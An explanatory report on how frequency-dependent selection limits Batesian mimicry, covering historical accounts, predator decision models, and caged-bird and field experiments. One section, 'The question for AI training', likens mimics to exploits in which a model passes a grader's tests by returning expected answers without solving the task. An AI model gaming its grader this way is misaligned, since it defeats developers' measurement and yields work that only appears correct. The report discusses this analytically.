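# Frequency-dependent limits on deception in honest signalling systems

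## What is frequency-dependent selection, and how could it limit deception?

Frequency-dependent selection is natural selection in which the success of a type of organism depends on how common that type is. Biologists use it to explain why some kinds of deception stay rare. For example, a harmless animal with the warning colours of a poisonous one escapes attack only while predators avoid those colours, and predators have less reason to avoid them as harmless mimics become more common.

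The classic case comes from the Amazon, where the English naturalist Henry Walter Bates collected insects for more than a decade. In 1862 he described slow-flying, conspicuous butterflies of the genus *Ithomia*, which swarmed in the forest. A few butterflies of the genus *Leptalis*, from a quite different family, flew among them, and he could not tell them from *Ithomia* until he had caught them and looked closely. Where one kind of *Ithomia* replaced another, the local *Leptalis* usually had a different pattern to match.

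Bates inferred that *Ithomia* and its relatives tasted bad. He had never seen birds or dragonflies chase their flocks, which would have been easy prey, and vermin tended to leave his drying specimens alone. He supposed that *Leptalis* had no such defence and survived because insect-eaters mistook it for *Ithomia*. His evidence was circumstantial. *Leptalis* was so scarce that he could not establish in the field whether predators singled it out, so he relied on having seen them attack other members of its family.

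*Mimicry* (Kikuchi and Pfennig, 2012) describes such cases in terms of three parties. The mimic (*Leptalis*) has evolved to resemble the model species (*Ithomia*) because the resemblance confuses the receiver (here a bird). Since the receiver encounters mimics and members of the model species as one class, this report calls them all look-alikes, and calls the fraction that are mimics the mimic share. Bates estimated that there was no more than one *Leptalis* per thousand *Ithomia*, a mimic share of about 0.1 per cent.

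In Batesian mimicry, a harmless species avoids attack by copying the warning signal of a defended one. In aggressive mimicry, a harmful species copies a harmless or helpful one to get close to its victims. Females of some fireflies, for example, imitate the mating signals of another species and eat the males that approach. Both kinds of mimic depend on receivers responding to the signal as though it were true.

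### The feedback loop

A type shows negative frequency dependence if it does worse as it becomes more common, and positive frequency dependence if it does better. Batesian mimicry should produce negative frequency dependence because of how receivers behave.

Suppose a forest holds 99 *Ithomia* for every *Leptalis*, and young birds learn by trying what they find. A bird that tries the look-alikes gets one that tastes foul 99 times in 100 and soon avoids the pattern. It therefore avoids the few *Leptalis* too. They survive better than undisguised butterflies of the same kind and leave more offspring, so the mimics' share rises.

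If the mimics' share rises to one in three, a third of the bird's attacks on look-alikes bring a good meal, so the bird takes longer to learn to avoid the pattern and has more reason to try it again later. Attacks on look-alikes increase, and fewer mimics survive because the pattern is their only protection. If their survival drops below that of undisguised butterflies, the disguise begins to die out and the mimics' share falls. Attacks on look-alikes then become unpleasant more often, and avoidance recovers. This feedback can hold mimics at a steady level in a system that might otherwise collapse.

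The statistician and geneticist Ronald Fisher pointed out in 1930 that the same limit applies to an inborn aversion as to a learned one. If birds lost more by passing over edible mimics than they gained by avoiding the model species, natural selection would not preserve the aversion for long. Selection works much more slowly than learning because it changes behaviour over generations rather than within a bird's lifetime.

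Frequency-dependent selection limits the proportion of mimics among mimics and models combined, not the total number of mimics. If the model species doubles in number, twice as many mimics can be protected without changing the chance that a bird's attack yields edible prey. The limit also varies with how noxious the model is. If the model is very noxious, attacking isn't worth the risk even when many look-alikes are edible.

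Mimicry can become less advantageous as it spreads and still remain advantageous. In *Hypotheses for the Adaptive Maintenance of Phenotypic Polymorphisms*, a review of why two or more distinct forms persist within a population, Falk, Webster and Rubenstein (2026) give the condition for a stable mixture: each form must do better than the other when it is rare. If the mimetic form is still ahead when every member of the species has it, nothing stops it from taking over. Heavier predation can then only limit the size of the whole population, as food, disease and other factors do, because no undisguised form is left to replace the mimics. Negative frequency dependence therefore doesn't guarantee a limit on the proportion of mimics, and whether it sets one in a given species is an empirical question.

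Receivers and model species may respond in other ways. Fisher noted that a member of the model species suffers when a bird mistakes it for a mimic, so selection favours individuals that look less like the mimic. Selection also favours birds that can tell the two apart. Both changes reduce the mimic's advantage, but birds that discriminate better remove the poorer mimics first, leaving the more accurate ones.

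### Where the idea came from

Bates treated a mimic's scarcity as evidence that it needed a disguise, not as a condition for the disguise to work. He inferred that the mimic *Leptalis* was poorly protected because it was scarce, and that its model, *Ithomia*, was safe because it was abundant. He also remarked that a mimetic species "need not always be a rare one", since it might breed fast, or its enemies might attack it less once the disguise was complete. Later writers made rarity more central. In 1888, the Oxford zoologist Edward Bagnall Poulton explained Bates's term "mimicry" as the resemblance of the rare to the abundant species.

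Alfred Russel Wallace described the loop in one sentence of *Darwinism* (1889). He wrote that whenever the edible mimic *Leptalis* became numerous, birds and other animals would surely discover that it was edible, and would then probably attack both the mimics and the model species. He proposed this as a check on imitation, but gave no numbers or observed examples.

Poulton gave a more general form of the argument in 1890, using camouflage rather than warning colours as his example. The caterpillars of some moths have a green form and a brown form, both camouflaged. He reasoned that since breeding from one form alone soon makes the other very rare, both must be useful if both stay common in nature. He explained that having two forms makes enemies search for a wider range of objects, so they spend more time for the same return. He described this as a benefit to the species, whereas a modern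 biologist would ask how having the rarer colour benefits each caterpillar.

Fisher joined the two lines of thought. He wrote that a Batesian mimic receives less protection the more numerous it is relative to its model species. If one butterfly species has two mimetic forms, each copying a different model species, then a form loses protection as it increases at the expense of the other, while the other gains protection, until both are equally protected. This is a stable balance in the modern sense, and it explained how several mimetic forms could persist in one species. Experimenters later tested the basic prediction, beginning with Jane Brower's work on starlings.

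### When numbers help

Bates had also found abundant, apparently well-defended butterflies that resembled one another, and his explanation did not cover them. He guessed that local physical conditions had made them look alike. The German-Brazilian naturalist Fritz Müller explained the resemblance in 1878 and 1879 with one of the first formal models in ecology.

Müller assumed that the birds of a district must attack a fixed number of distasteful butterflies of a given pattern each summer before they learn to avoid it. If that number is 100, and two defended species of 9,000 and 1,000 butterflies have different patterns, each species loses 100 butterflies. This is 1.1 per cent of the common species and 10 per cent of the rare one. If the two species share a pattern, the birds attack only 100 butterflies in total. These losses are divided in proportion to the species' numbers, 90 and 10, so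 each species loses 1 per cent. Both species benefit, but the benefit per head is 81 times as large for the rare species, which is the square of the 9 to 1 ratio of their numbers.

This is Müllerian mimicry, in which defended species share a signal and each benefits from the others' numbers. Assuming a fixed number of lessons is crude, since real birds forget and their avoidance changes by degrees, but each butterfly's risk of being killed would still fall as defended butterflies with the pattern became more common. The frequency dependence is therefore positive, and its consequences are the reverse of those in Batesian mimicry. A defended butterfly with a new and rare pattern is at a disadvantage because few birds have learned to avoid it. Fisher concluded that two warning patterns within one such species would not coexist stably unless something else maintained them, because the more common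 form would keep spreading until the other vanished.

So the same resemblance can produce opposite dynamics, depending on whether the newcomer has the property it signals. This may be hard to establish. Naturalists long took the viceroy butterfly of North America for a harmless mimic of the poisonous monarch, but it turned out to be unpalatable too. In intermediate cases, a weakly distasteful species may gain from resembling a strongly distasteful one while making the average look-alike less unpleasant, so the better-defended species loses. Whether the newcomer has the signalled property can also depend on the receiver. The fish *Plagiotremus townsendi* looks like a venomous blenny, and various predators eat it readily, but lionfish avoid it.

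### Rare compared with what?

Poulton's caterpillars and Bates's butterflies both do better when rare, but Falk and colleagues distinguish the two cases by which ratio matters. In what they call basic rarity, a form benefits because it is uncommon relative to other forms of its own kind. Predators often form a search image, a habit of looking for the prey they meet most, and overlook the rest. In deceptive mimicry, the relevant ratio is that of mimics to members of the model species.

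Their damselfly example shows how the two can be rival explanations of the same facts. In many damselfly species, some females have the colours of males and others do not. Mating can take hours, during which a female cannot feed or lay eggs and is exposed to predators, so she may gain by avoiding unwanted males. Males may mistake the male-coloured females for other males, which would be mimicry within a species, with males as both the model and the receivers. Or males may learn to recognise whichever female form they meet most, so that the rarer form escapes attention whatever it looks like.

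Counting the female forms alone could not distinguish mimicry from basic rarity, because mimicry also depends on the number of males. Suppose a pond has 100 males, 20 male-coloured females and 80 ordinary females. If another 100 males arrived, the male-coloured females would become safer under mimicry, because a damselfly in male colours would be more likely to be a male. Under basic rarity, their relative advantage would not change, since they would still be one female in five. If 80 ordinary females arrived instead, the male-coloured females would benefit under basic rarity, because they would be a smaller minority among females. Under mimicry, their colours would protect them only as much as before, because there would still be 20 mimics to 100 males.

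A form can do worse as it becomes more common even when no deception is involved. Crows that concentrate on the more common colour of adder, for example, produce this pattern without any false signal. To attribute the decline to failing deception, an observer needs to know how many members of the model species the receiver meets, and whether the receiver's response weakens as the proportion of mimics rises. Falk and colleagues complain that studies of supposed mimicry often don't measure these encounter rates. They add that more than one mechanism may act on the same population, so both explanations could hold.

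A frequency-dependent limit on deception differs from a disadvantage that stays the same however common the deception is. Some female white-necked jacobins, a species of hummingbird, look like males, and other hummingbirds harass them less at nectar sources. In a formal model that Falk and colleagues discuss, these females' bright plumage attracts predators at the nest. That risk affects whether the disguise is worth having, but it is the same whether 1% or half of females have male colours. The disguise becomes less useful as it spreads only because other birds respond to it less.

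### The question for AI training

A similar question arises in training AI models. Developers often have a model attempt many tasks and adjust its policy, the probability of each action in each situation, to favour behaviour that scores well. The scores come from a grader, which may be a person, a second model trained to predict people's ratings, or an automatic test. Graders are mostly right, but a model that writes software may, for instance, pass a test by returning the expected answers for the test cases without solving the general problem. Behaviour that gets a high score without doing what the score should measure is called an exploit. An exploit resembles a mimic in that it gets a reward that exists because the same outward sign usually accompanies good work. As exploits spread, a high score becomes a less reliable guide to quality. In the forest, birds that find too many edible look-alikes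 attack more of them, and the mimics lose their advantage. Whether exploits also become less rewarding as they become more common depends on what the grader does when its scores become less reliable.

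## How common can mimics become before their protection fails?

A bird that attacks a look-alike either gets a meal from a mimic or pays for attacking a defended animal. Let b be the value of the meal and c the cost of the mistake, in the same units, and let m be the mimic share. If the bird cannot tell the two apart, its average return from an attack is

mb − (1 − m)c.

Leaving the animal alone brings no gain or loss, so avoidance is the better choice while this average is below zero, which is true when m is less than c/(b + c).

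Suppose attacking a member of the model species harms the bird four times as much as eating a mimic benefits it, so that b = 1 and c = 4. The limit is then 4/5, or 80%. At a mimic share of 70%, most attacks bring a meal, but the bird still loses an average of 0.5 per attack. At 90%, it gains an average of 0.5. Mimics can therefore outnumber the model species by almost four to one before the bird does better by ignoring the warning.

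A mimic can be much more common than its model and still be protected if attacking a model harms a predator far more than eating a mimic benefits it. If the harm is 99 times the benefit, predators do better to avoid both species until mimics make up 99% of the combined population. The limit falls to 50% if the harm equals the benefit, and to 20% if the harm is a quarter of the benefit.

This calculation shows when a bird should change its behaviour if it already knows the mimic share, has nothing else to eat, and cannot tell one look-alike from another. Real predators may differ on each point, which would change the limit.

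### When the bird can partly tell them apart

Signal detection theory is the mathematics of deciding when uncertain evidence is good enough to act on. Oaten, Pearce and Smyth (1975) applied it to mimics in *Batesian Mimicry and Signal Detection Theory*, and Thomas Getty combined it with the theory of foraging in 1985. Mimics and members of the model species both vary in appearance, and the two ranges overlap, so whatever rule a bird uses, it will attack some defended animals and pass over some mimics. Kikuchi and Pfennig (2013), in *Imperfect Mimicry and the Limits of Natural Selection*, compare this to the balance between false positives and false negatives in a statistical test. The bird's best rule is to pick a cut-off in appearance and attack everything on the mimics' side of it.

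The cut-off comes from applying the c/(b + c) limit to each appearance separately. Suppose that 60% of mimics and 10% of the model species have a narrow stripe, and the rest of both have a broad one. If the limit is 80%, the bird should attack narrow-striped animals once more than 80% of them are mimics, which happens when mimics exceed 40% of all look-alikes. At 40%, every 100 look-alikes include 24 mimics and 6 models with narrow stripes, so mimics are 80% of the narrow-striped animals. By the same calculation, the bird should attack broad-striped animals once mimics exceed 90% of all look-alikes.

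So a bird that discriminates better lowers the limit for inaccurate mimics and raises it for accurate ones. In Getty's formal model, a predator becomes less choosy as mimics become more common. It attacks only the poorest mimics at first, then progressively better ones, so the chance of attack rises along an S-shaped curve. A more harmful model species flattens the curve. If mimics and model species look nearly identical, the curve steepens into a step, because the predator must attack all look-alikes or none, as in the first calculation.

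The same reasoning may explain why many mimics are inaccurate. If the model species is common or very harmful, a bird should avoid anything that resembles it even loosely, so a mimic gains little from a closer resemblance. *Model aversiveness and the evolution of imperfect Batesian mimics* (Pike and Burman, 2023) reports an experiment in which people acted as predators and sorted artificial patterns into mimics and model species. Some mistakes brought a mild electric shock and others only a vibration. The results fitted the prediction that when mistakes are more harmful to the predator, mimics can be less accurate and survive equally well. The experiment supports the decision theory, but because it used human volunteers, it cannot show how strongly wild predators select for accuracy.

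### Huheey's memory rule

In 1964 James Huheey proposed a formal model with a much simpler predator. It attacks look-alikes until it encounters a defended one, skips the next n look-alikes, and then starts again with no memory of earlier encounters.

Let p be the model species' share of look-alikes, so that p = 1 − m. If look-alikes arrive in random order, the bird makes 1/p attacks on average up to and including the first on a defended animal. It then skips n. Each cycle therefore covers 1/p + n look-alikes, of which the bird attacks 1/p, and its attack rate is

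(1/p) / (1/p + n) = 1/(1 + np).

Huheey's published formula, 1/(m + np), looks different from the one derived here because his n includes the defended animal that the bird attacked. *Optimal-Foraging Predator Favors Commensalistic Batesian Mimicry* (Honma, Takakura and Nishida, 2008) describes his rule as one in which the bird avoids look-alikes for the next n − 1 encounters. Replacing his n with n + 1 gives the formula derived here. The table shows the results for a bird that skips 10 look-alikes.

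| Model species' share (p) | Mimic share (m) | Average attacks per cycle | Look-alikes skipped per cycle | Attack rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10% | 1.1 | 10 | 10% |
| 0.7 | 30% | 1.4 | 10 | 12.5% |
| 0.4 | 60% | 2.5 | 10 | 20% |
| 0.1 | 90% | 10 | 10 | 50% |

Protection weakens slowly at first. Raising the mimic share from 10% to 60% only doubles the attack rate, because the bird still meets a defended animal every few attacks. Raising the share further, from 60% to 90%, weakens protection much more.

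### Where the mimics stop spreading

An attack rate alone doesn't show where mimics will stop. That also depends on how well they would do without the disguise. As an illustration, suppose the edible species also has a plain, non-mimetic form, and birds attack 30% of the plain animals they meet. If the two forms are otherwise equally successful, mimics will spread while birds attack fewer than 30% of look-alikes. With n = 10, the attack rate reaches 30% when

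1/(1 + 10p) = 0.3,

which gives p = 0.233. Mimics then make up about 77% of look-alikes. If their share drops to 60%, birds attack only 20% of look-alikes and the mimetic form gains on the plain one. If it rises to 90%, birds attack half of them and it loses ground. The mixture is therefore stable. The figures are invented to show how the balance arises and describe no real species.

A better-camouflaged plain form makes mimicry less worthwhile. If birds found and attacked only 10% of plain animals, mimics would stop increasing at 10% of look-alikes. If birds attacked fewer than one in eleven plain animals, mimicry could not get started, because a bird that skips 10 look-alikes after each attack still attacks one in eleven when all of them are defended.

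Whether mimics reach the limit also depends on the number of edible animals. At a mimic share of 77%, there are about 3.3 mimics for each member of the model species. If a forest holds 1,000 animals of the model species and 10,000 of the edible species, there are about 3,300 mimics and 6,700 plain animals at balance. If it holds only 2,000 of the edible species, all of them can become mimics without reaching the limit, and the plain form disappears, as in the takeover that Falk and colleagues describe.

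The break-even rule gives a slightly different equilibrium. Birds that knew the mimic share exactly would attack no look-alikes when it was below 80% and all of them when it was above, so mimics would increase to 80% and stop there. At exactly 80%, a bird does equally well whether it attacks or not, and the two forms of the edible species would do equally well if birds attacked 30% of look-alikes. The limit here depends only on b and c. The danger to the plain form determines how often birds attack at that limit, whereas under Huheey's rule it changes the limit itself.

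### Do predators count?

Huheey's model requires the predator to count the prey it skips. In *Mimicry: The Palatability Spectrum and its Consequences* (1984), the geneticist John Turner thought it very unlikely that a bird avoiding monarch butterflies "starts counting the number it sees and then attacks, say, the eleventh one". He expected avoidance to wear off with time instead.

This can remove the limit on mimics altogether. If a bird avoids the pattern for two hours after each bad experience and meets five look-alikes an hour, two of them defended, it skips 10 on average and attacks 20% of those it meets, as in the table. If there are another five mimics an hour, the model species' share falls from 0.4 to 0.2. Huheey's bird still skips 10, so it now attacks a third of look-alikes. The bird that waits two hours skips 20, so it still attacks 20%. In general, a bird that meets d defended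 animals an hour and stays away for t hours attacks a fraction 1/(1 + dt) of look-alikes. This fraction doesn't depend on the mimics' share, so mimics could multiply indefinitely and each would remain as safe as before.

A limit returns if eating a palatable mimic also makes the bird more likely to attack the next look-alike. Turner simulated a bird that sees a butterfly about every five minutes and starts with a 50% chance of attacking an unfamiliar pattern. One unpleasant butterfly cuts that chance to 10%, while a pleasant one raises it to 90%. The bird also forgets, so the effect of each experience halves in just under three hours.

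Another objection to Huheey's rule concerns Müllerian mimicry between defended species. Under the rule, a bird that meets only defended animals attacks one in eleven whether there are 100 or 10,000, so a second defended species gives the first no extra safety. If half of the animals are less distasteful and make the bird skip only the next 5 after an attack, it attacks one in 8.5, and the better-defended species is worse off. Honma and colleagues note that critics objected strongly to the conclusion that two defended species never benefit each other, and traced it to the rule's assumption that a bird's memory depends on encounters instead of time.

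It is also unclear whether natural selection would favour a bird that skips a certain number of look-alikes after attacking a defended one. If look-alikes come in random order and the bird already knows what share are mimics, it learns nothing about the next look-alike from attacking a defended animal, so it should attack all look-alikes or none. George Estabrook and David Jespersen found in 1974 that one of these extremes was best under most of the conditions they tried. Skipping a certain number makes more sense if defended animals occur in clusters, because the bird may then avoid the rest of the cluster.

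Honma and colleagues report that the rule predicts attack frequencies in several laboratory experiments with high accuracy, though the predators didn't behave as it describes. This supports using the formula to summarise how often birds attack, but is weak evidence that they keep count. Birds may also respond to conditions that have already changed. In experiments described in Getty and Krebs's *Lagging partial preference for cryptic prey*, great tits adjusted their attacks in the right direction when the proportions of camouflaged prey changed, but with a delay. Their behaviour best suited the average conditions over several hours, reaching back into the previous day. If birds treat mimics similarly, protection could take a while to weaken after a sudden increase in mimics and to recover after a sudden fall.

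### Other things to eat

When other food is available, a bird that attacks a look-alike loses time it could have spent on that food. Let g be what it could have gained in that time. Attacking is the better choice only if it brings more than g on average, so the limit rises from c/(b + c) to (c + g)/(b + c). With b = 1 and c = 4 as before, g = 0.5 raises the limit from 80% to 90%. If the bird could gain as much from other food as from a mimic, the limit reaches 100%, and it has no reason to attack look-alikes however many are mimics.

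Dill (1975), in *Calculated risk-taking by predators as a factor in Batesian mimicry*, built this effect into a simulation by making predators take fewer risks when they had more alternative prey. The predators also took fewer risks when the model species was more numerous relative to its mimics. Honma and colleagues combined alternative prey with learning and forgetting. Their simulated bird estimates the value of look-alikes from experience and attacks one only if that estimate is at least as high as the value of its other food. On a scale from 0 to 1, a member of the model species was worth 0.2 and a highly edible mimic 0.8. They simulated 5,000 birds for 1,000 time steps under each set of conditions.

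When other food was plentiful and as good as the mimics, adding mimics did not increase attacks on the model species. When other food was scarcer, highly edible mimics made the model species less safe. How quickly the birds learned mattered much less. The safety of look-alikes also depended more on how many individuals of the model species there were than on their ratio to the mimics, much as it does with the bird that stays away for two hours.

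If this is right, it weakens the evidence for negative frequency dependence. Many experiments keep the total number of prey constant, so each added mimic replaces a defended animal. Attacks may then increase because there are fewer defended animals to teach the predator, not because there are more mimics. When Honma and colleagues simulated such experiments, more mimics appeared to put the model species at greater risk, even where adding mimics alone would have done no harm.

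However, their result holds only if the alternative food is as good as the mimic and predators do not respond to extra prey by hunting more. Honma and colleagues argue that a predator with a varied diet may not notice changes in a small part of it, but they accept that it may switch to attacking mimics once mimics outnumber the model species. The usual limit could therefore return when the proportion of mimics is high.

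Alternative prey may also feed a larger population of predators. Kikuchi, Barfield and colleagues (2022) examined changing populations of both predators and alternative prey, because earlier theory had concentrated on how individual predators behave and learn. Plentiful food might make each bird less likely to attack mimics within a season, but over several years it might also increase the number of birds, and with it the number of attacks on mimics.

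### The cost of finding out

So far we have assumed that the bird knows roughly what it will get from an attack, but a young bird can find out only by attacking. Sherratt's talk *Exploration-exploitation models and the evolution of animal signals* treats this as a bandit problem, named after slot machines ("one-armed bandits"). A gambler who doesn't know the machines' odds must choose between playing the one that has paid best so far and trying another.

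A simplified case shows why a bird can benefit from attacking prey that are probably harmful. Suppose it meets a new pattern, and the animals with that pattern in its area are either all edible or all defended. It expects to meet N of them in its life and learns which kind they are from its first attack. If they are edible, it can eat all N, gaining b from each, and if they are defended, it loses c once and then leaves them alone. With b = 1 and c = 4, attacking is worthwhile on average if the chance that they are edible exceeds 4/(N + 4). This threshold is the familiar 80% for a bird that expects to meet only one, 20% for a bird that expects to meet 16, and only 4% for a bird that expects to meet 96.

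Information about a type of prey is worth more the more often a bird can use it, so birds should take greater risks with common prey than with rare prey. Sherratt uses this to explain why predators attack a larger number of unfamiliar, unpalatable prey before rejecting them when the prey are common. Lynn (2005) noted that existing learning models had failed to predict this behaviour, and used signal detection theory to explain it by the uncertainty that inexperienced predators face.

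Sampling has two opposite effects on the limit. Young birds that are still learning attack some look-alikes even when the mimic share is far below the level at which an experienced bird should attack. But once a bird stops sampling, it also stops learning, so it may go on avoiding mimics even if they later pass the break-even share. Turner suggested that when a bird occasionally attacks a pattern it normally avoids, the attack may be less a failure of memory than a way to keep up with changing conditions.

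The limit is lower when predators can test prey with less harm to themselves. Many defended insects taste bad before they do a bird any harm, so the bird can take a bite and let go. *Evolution of Diversity in Warning Color and Mimicry* (Mallet and Joron, 1999) describes birds at the monarch butterfly's winter roosts in Mexico that taste one butterfly after another, releasing most of them more or less unharmed, until they find a palatable one and eat it. If the harm to the bird is 0.25 from tasting a defended animal, compared with 4 from swallowing it, the limit falls from 80% to 20%. *Avian predators taste reject mimetic prey in relation to their signal reliability* suggests that predators may turn to tasting when visual signals become unreliable. Mimics that resemble the model species only from a distance would then lose their protection at a much lower frequency than the model's harmfulness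 suggests.

### What mimics cost the model species

In most of these accounts, mimics gain at the expense of the animals they copy. Under Huheey's rule with n = 10, birds attack 9% of the model species when it has no mimics. At the equilibrium with 77% mimics, they attack 30%, the same rate as for the plain, edible form. The warning signal then no longer reduces attacks on the animals that carry it, though a defended animal may still survive an attack that would kill a mimic. The effect was smaller in Turner's simulation, where the bird ate the model species only a little more often than an equally distasteful butterfly with no mimics.

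The more mimics harm the model, the stronger the selection Fisher described for models that look less like the mimic. Kikuchi and Pfennig call this "chase-away" selection and list Oaten and colleagues' work among the formal models that predict it. Mimics then have to evolve to match the model's new appearance, and an inaccurate mimic may be one that has not yet caught up.

A model species cannot easily escape its mimics by evolving a new warning pattern, because the new pattern starts out rare. Mallet and Joron analyse this using Müller's assumption that a fixed number of individuals die per pattern. Suppose that number is 10 and the model species has 1,000 members. Without mimics, birds kill 1% of them, and a new pattern would need 1,000 bearers to do equally well. If mimics raise the losses to 300, or 30%, a new pattern does better than the old one once it has 34 bearers. With only 20 bearers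 it still does worse, since half of them die. Mimics therefore make escape easier, but still not possible for a single mutant. The first few bearers would have to survive by luck or live in a small, isolated group.

Small changes partly avoid this problem, because birds also avoid animals that look slightly different from those they already avoid. But small changes are easier for mimics to follow. Turner simulated a model species whose members had one to five wing spots and an edible species whose members had none to four. Selection favoured more spots in both but acted much faster on the mimics, so the two species eventually looked the same. A mimic gains by looking more like the model species, whereas a member of the model species that looks less like the mimics also looks less like its own kind.

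A defended species is more likely to escape its mimics by evolving an appearance they can't easily copy. *Warning Signals Evolve to Disengage Batesian Mimics* (Franks, Ruxton and Sherratt, 2009) examines the idea that warning colours began this way, as defended animals became conspicuous to avoid being confused with edible ones. An edible animal that also becomes conspicuous loses its camouflage, which puts it at greater risk from predators that aren't fooled.

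Honma and colleagues doubt that the model species is usually under much pressure to evolve away from its mimics. In their simulation, mimics do it no harm when predators have plenty of other, equally good food, so it gains nothing by looking different. They add that many kinds of predator have similar inborn reactions to common warning patterns, which suggests that these patterns have stayed much the same over evolutionary time.

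## What have experiments and field counts found?

Formal models of mimicry differ on how protection should fail as mimics become more common. It should fail all at once under the break-even rule, gradually under Huheey's, and not at all if birds simply stay away for a few hours after each bad meal. Since 1960 biologists have tested such predictions on caged birds and, more recently, on wild predators.

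### Caged birds

Jane Brower (1960), in *Experimental Studies of Mimicry. IV*, gave captive starlings mealworms marked with a painted band. She had dipped some of the banded worms in quinine to make them bitter, and these represented the model species. The rest were mimics, with the same band but no quinine, so a starling could not tell them apart by sight. Mimics made up 10, 30, 60 or 90% of the banded worms, depending on the bird.

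The starlings rejected about 80% of the mimics when mimics made up 10%, 30% or 60% of the banded worms, but only 17% when mimics made up 90%.

Raising the mimic share from 10% to 60% made no clear difference to the proportion of mimics eaten, so Brower's figures look more like a threshold somewhere between 60% and 90% than the steady decline in protection that later summaries tend to describe. Finkbeiner, Salazar and colleagues (2018), in *Frequency dependence shapes the adaptive landscape of imperfect Batesian mimicry*, for example, write that birds ate more of the mimics as the percentage of unpalatable worms fell, which is true if only the two ends of the range are compared. Huheey's rule also fits the figures poorly. If the bird's memory is set to give a 20% attack rate at a mimic share of 60%, the rule predicts 10% at a share of 10% and 50% at a share of 90%, where the starlings took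 about 20% and 83%. Under the break-even rule, and ignoring other food, a threshold between 60% and 90% would mean that eating a bitter worm harmed a starling between 1.5 and 9 times as much as eating an edible one benefited it.

The evidence for the collapse comes from the only two birds Brower tested at 90%, which may have been unusually bold or slow to learn. Honma and colleagues' objection to such experiments also applies, since these birds had fewer chances to learn than the others. Only 10 of every 100 banded worms they could meet were bitter, compared with 40 for the birds at 60%.

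In *Imperfect Batesian mimicry* (1997), Mappes, Alatalo and Lindström tested great tits in conditions closer to those in the wild. The tits met prey one at a time in random order, and the warning signal was new to them. The mimics were imperfect copies, so a bird could in principle learn to tell them apart from the defended prey. Both mimics and defended prey survived better when there were fewer mimics, and mimics gained most when the defended prey outnumbered them. When the experimenters varied how bad the defended prey tasted, the worse-tasting kind survived significantly better, and there were signs that its mimics did too. Finkbeiner and colleagues cite a similar result, in which toads and frogs fed on honeybees took fewer mimics as the defended bees became more common.

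Mimics survive better when predators have other food, as theory predicts. Lindström, Alatalo and colleagues (2004), in *The Effect of Alternative Prey*, found that birds eliminated imperfect mimics from the prey population when alternative prey were scarce, but that selection against the mimics weakened when alternatives were abundant. Mimics may therefore make up a larger share of the population without losing protection in seasons when other food is plentiful, and a limit measured in captivity may not hold in the wild.

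### Paper butterflies in two forests

Finkbeiner and colleagues tested wild birds with paper butterflies. The presumed model, *Adelpha iphiclus*, and its presumed mimic, *Adelpha serpa*, differ only slightly, in the white of their wings. The team printed copies of both, matched the colours to what birds can see, and added soft plasticine bodies that would show beak marks. They also made copies of a palatable butterfly, *Junonia evarete*, and of an *Adelpha* species that does not live in the area.

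They put out 500 of each kind at a reserve in Costa Rica and another 500 of each at a research station in Ecuador. In each country, they placed five copies of each kind at 100 spots in the forest, at least 150 metres apart so that different birds would visit them. They checked for beak marks daily for four days.

| Paper butterfly (500 of each per country) | Attacks in Costa Rica | Attacks in Ecuador |
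|---|---|---|
| *A. iphiclus* (model species) | 30 | 10 |
| *A. serpa* (mimic) | 56 | 9 |
| *Junonia* (palatable) | 52 | 17 |
| Unfamiliar *Adelpha* | 51 | 20 |

In Costa Rica, birds attacked the mimic about as often as the palatable *Junonia*, so the resemblance gave it no visible protection. In Ecuador, they attacked the mimic and the model species equally, and both only about half as often as *Junonia*. As the theory requires, mimics were much rarer relative to the model species in Ecuador. The team counted 84 living butterflies of the model species and one mimic there (about 1% mimics), compared with 36 and 22 in Costa Rica (38%).

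This is some of the most direct field evidence for the limit, but it is weaker than it appears in the table. Nineteen attacks on the two species in Ecuador are too few to show that birds treated them alike. The claim also depends on the difference between the two countries, and a chi-squared test on the four counts (56 and 30 in Costa Rica, 9 and 10 in Ecuador) shows that a difference this large would arise by chance about 15% of the time. Finkbeiner and colleagues argue that low numbers do not explain the result, because the model species drew a similar share of all attacks in both places, 16% in Costa Rica and 18% in Ecuador. This shows that the model species had similar protection in both countries, but the figure for the mimic in Ecuador remains just as uncertain.

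The study also compared only two places, however many spots each contained, and they differed in more than the share of mimics. Birds in Ecuador attacked less than a third as many paper butterflies overall, possibly because they had more to eat or there were fewer of them. Nobody had measured the toxicity of the adult butterflies, so the team inferred it from the caterpillars' food. *A. iphiclus* feeds on a plant family rich in alkaloids, while *A. serpa* feeds mostly on harmless plants.

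The mimic share in Costa Rica is uncertain. Finkbeiner and colleagues contrast their 38% with the 60% at which Brower's mimics were still safe, and conclude that protection can fail at a much lower mimic share than she found. But *A. serpa* rarely enters baited traps, so a count that includes trapped butterflies probably understates the mimic share. Counting only sighted and netted butterflies gives 18 of the model species and 22 mimics, or 55% mimics. The share also varied with the season. From January to March 2016, just before the trial and during its first weeks, the team recorded 12 mimics and only one member of the model species, or 92% mimics.

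If the birds were responding to recent encounters, the Costa Rican result agrees with Brower's, since it falls in the range where the starlings also stopped rejecting mimics. If the birds remembered butterflies from the previous year, as some vertebrate predators apparently can, the lower figures are more relevant. The team recommends repeating the trial at the same site when *A. iphiclus* is common, which would help show which explanation is right.

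The Costa Rican birds still heeded the warning signal. They attacked the model species only about half as often as the mimic, so they must have been telling the two apart. The mimic lost its protection because birds used a small difference in its wings. In Ecuador, the white patches of the two species differ even more, yet birds showed no sign of using the difference. Signal detection theory predicts this, because a bird that rarely meets a mimic gains little by looking closely.

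### Islands, bays and beak marks

Comparing many populations, or following one for many years, reduces the chance that a result is due to some peculiarity of a single forest. The swallowtail *Papilio polytes* suits such studies because its females come in two forms. Some mimic an unpalatable butterfly, *Pachliopta aristolochiae*, and the others look like the non-mimetic males. If the limit works as Fisher described, the mimetic form should be more common where the model species is more abundant.

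Tsurui-Sato, Sato and colleagues (2019), in *Evidence for frequency-dependent selection maintaining polymorphism in the Batesian mimic Papilio polytes*, tested this in the Ryukyu Islands of southern Japan. They netted butterflies between 2014 and 2017 and obtained large enough samples from five islands. Across these islands, the fraction of *P. polytes* females that were mimetic rose with the fraction of look-alikes that belonged to the model species.

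Mimetic females were more common on islands where the model species' fraction was higher, with a correlation of about 0.9 after allowing in turn for mitochondrial DNA, distance and climate. The team checked these other factors because mimetic females could be common on neighbouring islands simply because the butterflies there are related, even if the two forms were equally successful. None of the three explained where mimetic females were common. A survey of seven islands in 1982 had found the same pattern. On one of them, Miyako, the proportion of mimetic females rose quickly between 1975 and 1989, after the model species became established.

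The change on Miyako is useful evidence because the order of events fits the explanation. The overall pattern also points to deceptive mimicry rather than rarity alone, because if only rarity mattered, the numbers of another species would make no difference.

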